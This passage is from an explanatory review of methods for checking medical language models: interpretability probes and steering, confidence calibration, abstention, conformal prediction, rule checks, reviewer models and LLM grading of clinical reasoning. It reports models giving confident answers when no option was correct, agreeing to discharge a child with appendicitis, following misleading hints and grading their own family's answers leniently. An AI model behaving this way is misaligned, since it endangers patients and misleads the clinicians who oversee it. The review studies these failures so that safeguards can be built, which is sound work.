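Basu and colleagues tested whether steering could make a model act on the hazards their probe detected. For Qwen, they took the difference between the average activations for hazards the model caught and those it missed, and added it to the model's activations while it wrote its reply. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had originally caught. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five and made the model miss another five, which was no better than adding a random direction.

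Even the best result may be optimistic, because the researchers derived the direction from the same cases they tested it on. Their improved keyword search also found about 40 more hazards in the original replies, so some "corrections" may only be changes in wording. The results for hazards do not show how often steering turned harmless cases into false alarms.

They had less success with Steerling-8B, a model whose design includes 33,732 medical concepts that users can adjust. Changing the concepts related to a hazard corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts had similar effects.

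Steering Qwen with sparse-autoencoder features neither corrected any missed detections nor lost any correct ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. Steering may also have failed because the autoencoder was poor. They trained it on 62,662 tokens, whereas the *JMIR AI* proposal describes training on tens of billions. About 1,455 of the autoencoder's features were active for each token, which is not very sparse. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar problem in medical question answering, where probes could detect failures that a fixed steering direction did not correct.

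### Labels, lost information and access

A person or another model has to label each feature. Ahsan and Wallace found one with the published label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that responded to heart-valve replacements in clinical notes. They had another language model write new labels from medical text. Doctors can also disagree about what to call a feature. The *JMIR AI* proposal gives the example of a feature that responds to chest pain, troponin and part of an ECG, which one physician might call a heart attack and another unstable angina. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided subjective labels by using billing codes, but their 17 groups are too broad to distinguish a heart attack from heart failure.

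The decoder's copy is also incomplete. One of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced 97.4% of the variation in a medical model's activations, and the missing 2.6% could matter for a particular patient. Some concepts may not appear as separate features. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of credit decisions, used steering to show that race affected a model's decisions, but found no feature for race using sparse autoencoders. An auditor who finds no race feature therefore can't conclude that race has no influence.

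These methods also require access to a model's activations. A hospital can get these from an open model that it runs itself, but a commercial chat service normally returns only text. Ahsan and colleagues therefore used OLMo, although the bias they were following up had first appeared in GPT-4.

### Reading individual neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because individual neurons, the units in a network that each produce a single number, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage.

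He counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately in Qwen3-32B and estimated that about 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how much weight weak responses get and what counts as one function.

Other studies support parts of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) had already found that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features can. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a larger Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The paper's written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison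 passages were random text, and ruling those out is easier than telling sepsis from another serious infection.

Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026). One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

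Even if individual neurons were readable, a whole decision would not be easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by inneratom-ai (2026), reports that in tests on 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

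If the neuron findings hold for medical text, auditors could examine a model without training an autoencoder or introducing its reconstruction errors. They would still need access to the model and reliable labels, and would have to test whether a neuron affects the recommendation.

### Developers, auditors and clinicians

Developers can use this evidence now because they have the activations and can rerun a case with changes. Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it has shifted from trying to explain whole networks to monitoring models and investigating unwanted behaviour. A medical developer could similarly investigate a missed heart attack by testing whether a race or sex feature had changed the triage advice. Independent auditors could do the same with open models, or with commercial ones if the developer gave them access.

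Hospitals that run an open model could also use a probe as a separate alarm. Basu and colleagues suggest sending a case to a person when the probe detects a hazard that the model's reply does not mention. This needs no steering, so it leaves the model's answers unchanged. The hospital would have to measure missed hazards and false alarms on its own patients.

There is less evidence that internal features can help judge an answer's quality. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had an orthopaedic resident and a medical student compare pairs of replies to questions about muscles, bones and joints. The raters preferred the reply with stronger activation of the relevant disease group in 56% of pairs, which could be due to chance. This share rose to 76% in the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in activation.

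The *JMIR AI* proposal suggests showing features to clinicians within the electronic record, but it describes sparse autoencoders as auditing tools that can't establish whether a recommendation is correct or safe. In the chest-pain clinic, the physician couldn't tell from an active "heart attack" feature whether the patient was having one, or whether the feature had affected the advice. It would be more useful for her to check the troponin report and rerun the case with a different troponin value.

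## Confidence estimates, abstention and automatic checks

A hospital can also apply controls to a model's finished answer before it reaches the clinician. Software can estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong, withhold it and pass the case to a person (abstention), or compare it with fixed safety rules. A physician can use a confidence estimate to judge how far to rely on an answer, but not to learn why the model gave it. The estimate could be 95% whether the model relied on the troponin result or on a consultant's guess in the referral letter.

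### Stated percentages and token probabilities

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. The model predicts this figure as text, just as it predicts its reasons, so researchers have to compare it with how often the model is right. Calibration is agreement between the two: of all the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Researchers usually sort n answers into groups B_m with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

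$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in a group and conf is the group's average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 54 right (90%), then gives 40 at 70% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Confidence figures help a clinician find errors only if wrong answers tend to get lower figures than right ones. A low ECE doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 89% of the time and states 89% for every answer has an ECE of zero, but a clinician can't use its figures to choose which answers to check.

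Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, found that models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Twelve models answered 1,965 exam questions, giving each of the four options a confidence percentage, with the four adding up to 100%. Their confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Even the largest gap, for Llama 3 70B, was about six points. Weaker models also tended to be more confident. Qwen2 7B averaged about 76% confidence but answered only 46% correctly, while GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence and answered 74% correctly.

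Some newer models are fairly well calibrated on exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 medical subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060, GPT-5 0.063 and GPT-4o 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. The average ECE across models ranged from 0.041 for skin questions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to interpret that value as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten.

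Newer models are not always better calibrated, though. On the non-medical benchmark *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error of 0.069, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had one of 0.344. Calibration may also be worse outside exams. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that three models' average confidence was 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, and that it barely changed with how sure the dermatologists were about a case. When Gemini 3 Flash gave its top rating, it agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases would therefore miss many of the hard ones.

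Software can also read confidence from the probabilities a model computes for its tokens. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" serves as the model's confidence in option B. These raw probabilities are often too high, but developers can correct them with a single number, the temperature T:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where z_i is the model's raw score for option i. With two options and T = 2, a probability of 90% becomes 75%. The order of the options stays the same. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models whose ECE was 0.242 to 0.486, and removed 82% to 93% of that error by choosing a suitable temperature.

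Hospitals can't always get these probabilities. OpenAI, for example, does not release them for its reasoning models, according to *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026). The probabilities are also harder to interpret in free text, because synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability between them, which makes the model's confidence look lower than it is.

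### Agreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by measuring how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe the procedure, which in the chest-pain clinic would go as follows:

1. The program asks the assistant the same question ten times, with the usual randomness.
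2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The program calculates the entropy of the groups from the share p_i of answers in each.

Suppose seven answers mean a heart attack, two mean a blood clot in the lung and one means reflux. Then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

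Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten answers with different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

The calculation doesn't account for how serious each diagnosis is. The result would be 0.80 whether the two dissenting answers named a pulled muscle or a tear in the aorta, although the tear should worry a physician far more. The grouping can also be too strict. Every heart attack is an acute coronary syndrome but the reverse isn't true, so the program would put "heart attack" and "acute coronary syndrome" in separate groups even though both call for the same urgent review.

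Across five sets of questions, one of them biomedical, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. Most of the models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten somewhat newer open models on clinical questions, and semantic entropy again did best overall.

Entropy can't detect errors that a model makes every time. If the assistant learned an outdated troponin threshold in training, all ten answers may repeat it, which would make the entropy zero. A misleading referral letter could have the same effect, since the models in Afolabi and colleagues' study usually followed wrong hints. Answers that agree can also rest on different reasons, as Bolla and colleagues warned.

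Agreement among a model's repeated answers isn't always a better guide than its stated confidence percentage. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, asked four models about 94 cases, 20 times each. The table gives the AUC for each measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Stated percentage, first answer | Share of answers that agree | Both combined |
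|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The combined score multiplies the share of answers that agree by their average stated confidence. With only 94 cases, most of these differences could be due to chance, but the gap for Gemini is large. A hospital would have to test each model separately.

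Twenty runs per question also take time and money. Testoni and Calixto tried a signal for reasoning models that needs only one run. They counted the words, questions and uses of "Wait" in the chain of thought, then fitted a simple formula to predict whether the answer was right. For a DeepSeek R1 model, the formula had an AUC of 0.793, compared with 0.837 for semantic entropy from ten runs. The formula ignores the chain's clinical content, so it can work even when the chain is unfaithful.

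### Sets of possible diagnoses

When a model is unsure, a short list may be more useful than one answer with a low percentage. Conformal prediction returns a set of diagnoses, and the hospital chooses how often the set should include the right one. For a rate of 90%, it works like this:

1. The hospital collects past cases with known diagnoses. For each, a program calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
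2. The program sorts the N scores and takes as its cut-off q the one in position (N + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than q.

If q is 0.85, the set includes each diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 60% for a heart attack, 25% for a clot in the lung, 10% for reflux and 5% for a pulled muscle, the set is heart attack and clot. In general, if C(x) is the set for patient x, y the true diagnosis and α the share of misses the hospital accepts,

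$$P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it depends on exchangeability, which means that the new patient and the past cases were equally likely to appear in any order. The assumption fails if a hospital calibrates on last year's emergency patients and then uses the system in a kidney clinic, or if the developer updates the model after calibration.

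The guarantee is also an average over patients, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If one patient in ten is unusual, and the sets include the right diagnosis for 95% of ordinary patients but only 45% of unusual ones, the overall rate is still 90%.

In tests on exam questions, Mariya's sets included the right answer at a rate within 0.6 percentage points of the chosen one in all 24 settings. But at 90% they contained 63% to 89% of the available options on average, which narrows the possibilities very little. In Testoni and Calixto's tests, the sets from Llama 3.1 70B averaged only 1.08 options but included the right one 85.5% of the time, short of the 90% target. Those from DeepSeek R1 included it 93.8% of the time and averaged 1.18 options. These questions came with four options each, whereas a clinic would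 first have to list the possible diagnoses. A disease missing from that list could never appear in a set.

### A threshold for abstention

To decide which answers need review, a hospital can compare the cost of a review with the expected cost of an error. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, c_e the cost of an error and c_r the cost of a review. An unreviewed answer costs p × c_e on average, so it is worth giving only when

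$$p\,c_e < c_r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

If an error is 20 times as bad as a review, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/20, or 5%, and otherwise abstain.

This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only 80% of them, each review prevents less harm and the limit rises to 1/(0.8 × 20), or 6.25%. The ratio of 20 is a judgement about harm and staff time. It should be much higher for a possible heart attack than for a choice between two antacids.

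The rule also needs calibrated confidence estimates. If the assistant is right only 86% of the time when it states 96% confidence, the hospital will let those answers through, and the average loss from each will equal that of 2.8 reviews (0.14 × 20). Keeping only the most confident answers may not lower the error rate enough. When Mariya kept only the fifth of English questions on which Qwen2.5 7B was most confident, the model's error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. That is still almost twice the 5% limit, so at a ratio of 20 the hospital should review those answers too.

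Confidence scores are particularly risky for unusual patients because a hospital has few similar past cases to check the scores against. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave patients from unfamiliar settings the same confidence score as textbook cases. A confidence threshold would therefore let both through. A safer policy would send some groups to a person regardless of the score, such as pregnant patients if the hospital had not tested the model on them.

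### Whether models abstain when they should

A developer can also let the model decide whether to answer by telling it that it may decline. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose an option 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the time. A prompt that stressed caution lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but also became less accurate on questions that had a correct option. For the other four models, accuracy on those questions fell by only about one point.

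Missing options are an artificial test, but the models also answered too readily in conversations. When a patient's question lacked important details and did not sound urgent, they gave specific advice without asking for them in 73% to 96% of cases, as judged by other language models. That rate fell to 5% to 36% when the question sounded urgent. One harder request described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to discharge the child with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 went along with the plan even with the cautious prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

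In Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, models also rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models and found that how often they abstained depended on the wording of the abstention option. Many chose it less often than random guessing would. Giving models more information can make them abstain less. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions that the patient's record could not answer. They abstained 88% to 99% of the time when they saw only the last visit, but 70% to 91% when they saw the full record.

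An assistant could also ask for a missing result instead of abstaining. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested this by showing GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the information on each of 50 synthetic patients. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item or pass the case to a clinician. At least two of them chose different options in 137 of the 200 resulting situations.

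The researchers also tested Qwen without the option to ask, so it could only diagnose or abstain. When it could ask, Qwen avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses it made in this version, but it also no longer made 43 of the 105 correct ones. It made new errors on other cases, so the total number of errors barely changed.

| Qwen's choices | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Left for a clinician | Cost in reviews, if an error costs 20 |
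|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 | 703 |
| Diagnose, ask or pass on | 78 | 30 | 92 | 692 |
| Clinician reviews everything | – | – | 200 | 200 |

The last column applies the threshold rule to Yang and Wu's counts and assumes that clinicians make no mistakes. At this ratio, both policies cost more than three times as much as reviewing every case, because more than a fifth of the diagnoses Qwen gave instead of abstaining were wrong. Most of the cases were deliberately incomplete, so Qwen might make fewer errors in a working clinic. But it also requested more information in half of the cases that were already complete.

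### Rules for doses, allergies and interactions

Fixed rules can stop some dangerous answers however confident the model is. Before the clinician sees a recommendation, a program can check each drug in it in three ways:

- **Dose.** The program multiplies the patient's weight by the permitted dose per kilogram and applies any limit for poor kidney function. For a 15 kg child and a limit of 15 mg/kg of paracetamol, the most it allows at once is 225 mg, so it blocks a misplaced decimal point that turns this into 2,250 mg.
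- **Allergy.** It looks up the drug's class as well as its name. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so a recorded penicillin allergy should stop it.
- **Interaction.** It compares the new drug with everything the patient already takes. If the chest-pain assistant suggests nitroglycerin for a patient on sildenafil, the program finds the pair in its table and blocks the advice, because together the drugs can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

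These checks depend on a complete and accurate record. If the patient bought the sildenafil online and nobody wrote it down, the program misses the interaction. If someone entered the child's weight in pounds as kilograms, the program allows more than twice the safe dose. An empty allergy list should count as unknown, just as a pending troponin should not count as zero. The program also has to find the drug and dose in the model's answer, which is much more reliable if the model must enter them in separate fields.

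The rules can't detect a wrong choice of drug. A correct dose of an antacid passes all three checks even if the patient is having a heart attack. The rules also don't detect when the model omits a treatment it should have recommended.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can look for errors of this wider kind by reviewing the case and the first model's answer, then either approving the answer or sending it to a clinician. This helps less when the two models make the same mistakes. If the first model is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer misses a fifth of those errors, the reviewer approves a wrong answer in 2% of cases. But if half of the first model's errors come from false information that both models have learned, the reviewer misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, which raises the figure to 6%.

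Errors can overlap heavily even between very different models. In Mannocci and colleagues' diabetes system, the random forest and Mixtral were both wrong for about 18% of patients, compared with about 7% if their errors had been independent. Some patients' data would probably have misled any model. Omar and colleagues similarly caution that when several models' confidence scores are combined, models that are all overconfident may reinforce one another.

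*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an arrangement that needs only one model, which checks its own answer before finalising it. The model will probably miss more of its own errors than a different model would. A reviewing model may also follow the answer it is shown, as models follow hints, so it may be safer to have a second model answer the case before it sees the first model's answer. Disagreement between the two would then be a reason to refer the case. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* suggests also using disagreement between models to test whether a model's stated confidence is reliable enough for deciding which cases to refer.

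Models that review answers can be overconfident too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and models could abstain when grading clinical answers. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, but not all of the models did. When a reviewing model wrongly approves an answer, nothing prompts a clinician to look again.

### When checks refer too many cases

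Making any of these checks stricter would catch more errors but give clinicians more false alarms to read. Suppose the assistant answers 200 cases a day and gets 10 wrong. A strict check flags 9 of the 10 errors and a fifth of the 190 correct answers, so clinicians receive 47 cases, 38 of them false alarms. A looser check flags 7 errors and 10 correct answers.

The strict check is better only if clinicians read all 47 cases carefully. If they review 17 cases carefully and correct 90% of the errors among them, the looser check prevents about six errors a day. If they rush through 47 cases and correct only half the errors, the strict check prevents between four and five. With a heavier workload, each review also makes other patients wait longer.

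Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, recommend monitoring the number of alerts and how often clinicians override them. A high override rate can mean that the alerts are wrong or that clinicians have stopped reading them. The hospital would need to review a sample of overridden alerts to tell which. It would also need to review a sample of answers that passed every check to estimate how many errors the checks had missed.

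## Scoring the quality of clinical reasoning

A clinician who reviews a referred case usually has the model's written reasons as well as its answer, but most tests of medical models grade only the answer. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond MedQA* that multiple-choice scores are easy to calculate but do not show how a model decided, and that a model guessing among four options still gets 25%. Researchers can grade the written reasons by comparing them with an expert's rationale, asking clinicians to rate them, checking them against a list of points for that case, or having another language model grade them.

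### Similarity to an expert's rationale

The cheapest method measures how closely the model's wording matches a reference. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, skipping any words in between. If that series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose a cardiologist writes this 12-word reference for a patient in the chest-pain clinic: "The troponin is raised and the pain is not due to reflux."

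| Model's rationale (11 words each) | L | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The troponin is raised and the pain is due to reflux." | 11 | 22/23 = 0.96 |
| "Reflux does not explain her symptoms, and cardiac markers are high." | 1 | 2/23 = 0.09 |

The first rationale could send a patient with a heart attack home with an antacid, but it scores 0.96 because it lacks only the word "not". The second is correct but scores 0.09. Newer measures such as BERTScore can count "high" and "raised" as similar, but they still compare texts word by word, so one missing "not" may barely change the score.

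*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five similarity measures on MedThink-Bench, 500 difficult questions for which medical experts had written out the reasoning steps. The measures' correlations with experts' scores ranged from −0.17 to 0.45, where 1 would be perfect.

### Clinicians' ratings

Clinicians can recognise both a paraphrase and a reversed negation, and rating scales make their judgements easier to compare. Educators designed one scale, R-IDEA, for trainee doctors' admission notes. It gives up to 4 points for the case summary and up to 2 each for the differential diagnosis, the explanation and the alternatives considered. A total of at least 6 out of 10 counts as high-quality reasoning.

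Communication and diagnostic precision need separate scales because good writing can hide a wrong diagnosis. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated models' reasoning about 40 rare cases on seven scales from 0 to 1, as researchers progressively removed clues from each case. With the fewest clues, diagnostic precision averaged 0.453, but GPT-4o mini still scored 0.881 for communication.

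Expert grading is slow. In Zhou and colleagues' study, it took about 62 hours on average, compared with about five hours for a language model and nine minutes for the similarity measures.

### Checklists for each case

A checklist scores a response on yes-or-no questions about one patient rather than on a general impression. For the chest-pain clinic, it might include whether the response mentions the raised troponin, recommends same-day review, and addresses a possible tear in the aorta before suggesting a clot-dissolving drug. Physicians can give important items more weight and subtract points for harmful advice.

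The weights in a rubric can change how well a model appears to perform. The survey *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues with five scenarios and 184 weighted criteria. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. With equal weights, the high scores on simple criteria would have hidden much of the failure on critical ones.

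Writing a checklist for every case takes a lot of work, so some researchers let a language model write it. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how clinicians' and models' checklists ranked the same outputs. In the first four experiments, clinicians' checklists agreed better with each other than with the models' (median rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.57, against 0.34 to 0.44). In the last three, the models' checklists agreed with the clinicians' at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other, partly because agreement among clinicians had fallen to 0.38 to 0.43.

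### Language models as graders

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check each rationale r for the set S of steps that experts considered necessary:

$$R = \frac{|\{s \in S : r \text{ supports } s\}|}{|S|}$$

In one case, a man in hospital after a stroke developed a fever, a cough and a new shadow on his chest X-ray. The experts listed three steps: the findings suggest a bacterial infection, the patient has caught pneumonia in hospital, and the usual cause in such patients is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama 3.3 70B made the first two steps but named a different bacterium, so it scored 2/3 and its answer was wrong. The formula measures only completeness, so a rationale with all three steps and an invented allergy would still score 3/3.

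When the grader was given the experts' steps, its scores correlated well with the experts' scores (0.68 to 0.87). Without those steps, the correlation was 0.01 to 0.27, and the grader scored every model between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. A high correlation does not rule out leniency, because a grader that added 0.2 to each of the experts' scores would still correlate perfectly with them.

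Weak graders can be lenient even when they have the correct diagnosis. Ajmal and colleagues collected 142 outputs that physicians had given very low scores and asked four models to grade them. GPT-4o mini passed 48%, and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score. One output's reasoning contained clues to a blockage at the stomach's outlet, but its final answer named a blockage further along the gut. The automated graders gave it full marks. All four graders were small or old models. The 142 outputs also include any that scored very low on at least one of the seven scales, so some may have failed for incompleteness rather than a wrong diagnosis.

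Models also tend to favour their own answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, four of five models marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did.

### Measuring agreement

Two graders who mark most rationales as sound will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

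Here p_o is the share of judgements on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose two physicians each mark 80 of 100 reasoning steps as sound, and their judgements match on 84 of the steps. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.50. If each had marked only half the steps as sound, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

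In the German study, ten physicians marked short answers as right or wrong. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. The table compares this study with two that graded longer responses, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *CLR-voyance* (2026), which covers decisions about hospital inpatients.

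| Study | Kappa among human graders | Kappa between model and physicians |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters* | 0.71 (each against the majority of the other nine) | 0.69 (Gemini 3 Flash, the best of nine) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.81 (each against the other two) | 0.86 |
| *CLR-voyance* | 0.70 | 0.42 (Qwen3-32B) |

Good model graders can therefore come close to a physician on some tasks, but agreement depends on what they grade. In *CLR-voyance*, kappa was 0.53 for accuracy and 0.24 for communication. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, physicians agreed least about whether a response had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, with individual kappas of 0.48 to 0.69. A model can hardly match physicians' judgments when the physicians disagree with each other. Larger models are also not always better graders. On 82,500 checklist decisions in *ClinConsensus* (2026),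 the small Qwen3-8B matched physicians slightly better than GPT-5.1 did.

Specific questions bring scores closer to experts' judgments. *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of personal health assistants, raised agreement with experts from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79 by replacing general principles with yes-or-no items. It also matters which statistic a study reports, because raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 model graders in which the difference was 33 to 41 percentage points.

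### What existing instruments measure and miss

Jiang and colleagues found no single instrument that covers clinical reasoning over a patient's whole record. Existing instruments cover correctness best. MedR-Bench, for example, compares models' reasoning with published reports of 1,453 cases. Completeness needs a separate score, because models on MedR-Bench wrote mostly accurate steps but left out critical ones. Models can also cover most of the required points without being accurate. On expert tasks from nine fields, including medicine, models covered more than two thirds of the checklist items on average, but the best model's combined score for accuracy and coverage was only 33.4%.

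Some checklists subtract points for harmful advice. Jiang and colleagues propose also capping the total score when a response omits something critical, so that a model can't make up for a missed emergency with good communication.

Tests of how models handle uncertainty are newer. One study labelled doctors' level of certainty about findings in 1,200 clinical documents. Models preserved that level less than half the time. In other cases they changed it, for example by turning a "possible" finding into a definite one. In another test, models received new information about a case and had to rate how much it changed the likelihood of a diagnosis. They chose extreme changes more often than an expert panel did.

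Jiang and colleagues found no test of whether a model treats a later entry as replacing an earlier one, as when a cardiologist corrects the first reading of an ECG. They also found only one clinical study of faithfulness, Afolabi and colleagues' ablation test. That count is too low, since Bolla and colleagues and Xu and colleagues ran similar tests in 2026. One person screened the survey's sources, and the team did not keep a full record of its searches.

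### Two benchmarks from 2026

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has 1,536 items. Physicians wrote its 6,411 scoring criteria and linked each medical claim to the source text that supports it. A response earns a share of the available points, or none if it contains a serious safety error. Ten models answered 97.5% to 99.7% of the multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly. Their scores fell to 0.29–0.66 when a short case stated the clinical question. When they received a real laboratory report and had to work out the problem themselves, they scored 0.18–0.45, with OpenEvidence the highest.

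On the laboratory reports, the models' average scores by stage were 0.77 for identifying the relevant findings, 0.39 for calculations, 0.37 for applying a rule to the patient and 0.16 for recommending what to do next. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score for recommendations, at only 0.25. The average for matching findings to evidence was also about 0.16, but that score is partly unfair because responses had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, and the prompt had not asked for one.

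Longer responses also scored higher. When the researchers asked two models for more or less detail, scores rose by about 0.06 for every extra 1,000 characters. No physicians took the test, so we can't tell whether a doctor would score higher than 0.45.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. In three rounds, from the first clinic visit to the final treatment plan, the models had to request each test result before committing to a diagnosis and treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Yet 91% of the 1,008 graded reasoning traces reached the R-IDEA threshold for high quality.

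These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 56.3% is an average with partial credit and the 91% is a pass rate for the 17 models that released their full reasoning, but the contrast is still informative. In the last round, models requested only about a quarter of the available information and often missed the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. A model can reason well from the results it has and still be wrong because it requested too few.

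The R-IDEA scores also came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and one of the researchers checked only 50 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first, with 9.58 out of 10. Models often give higher scores to answers from their own family, so independent physicians need to confirm that ranking.

### Right answers with flawed reasons

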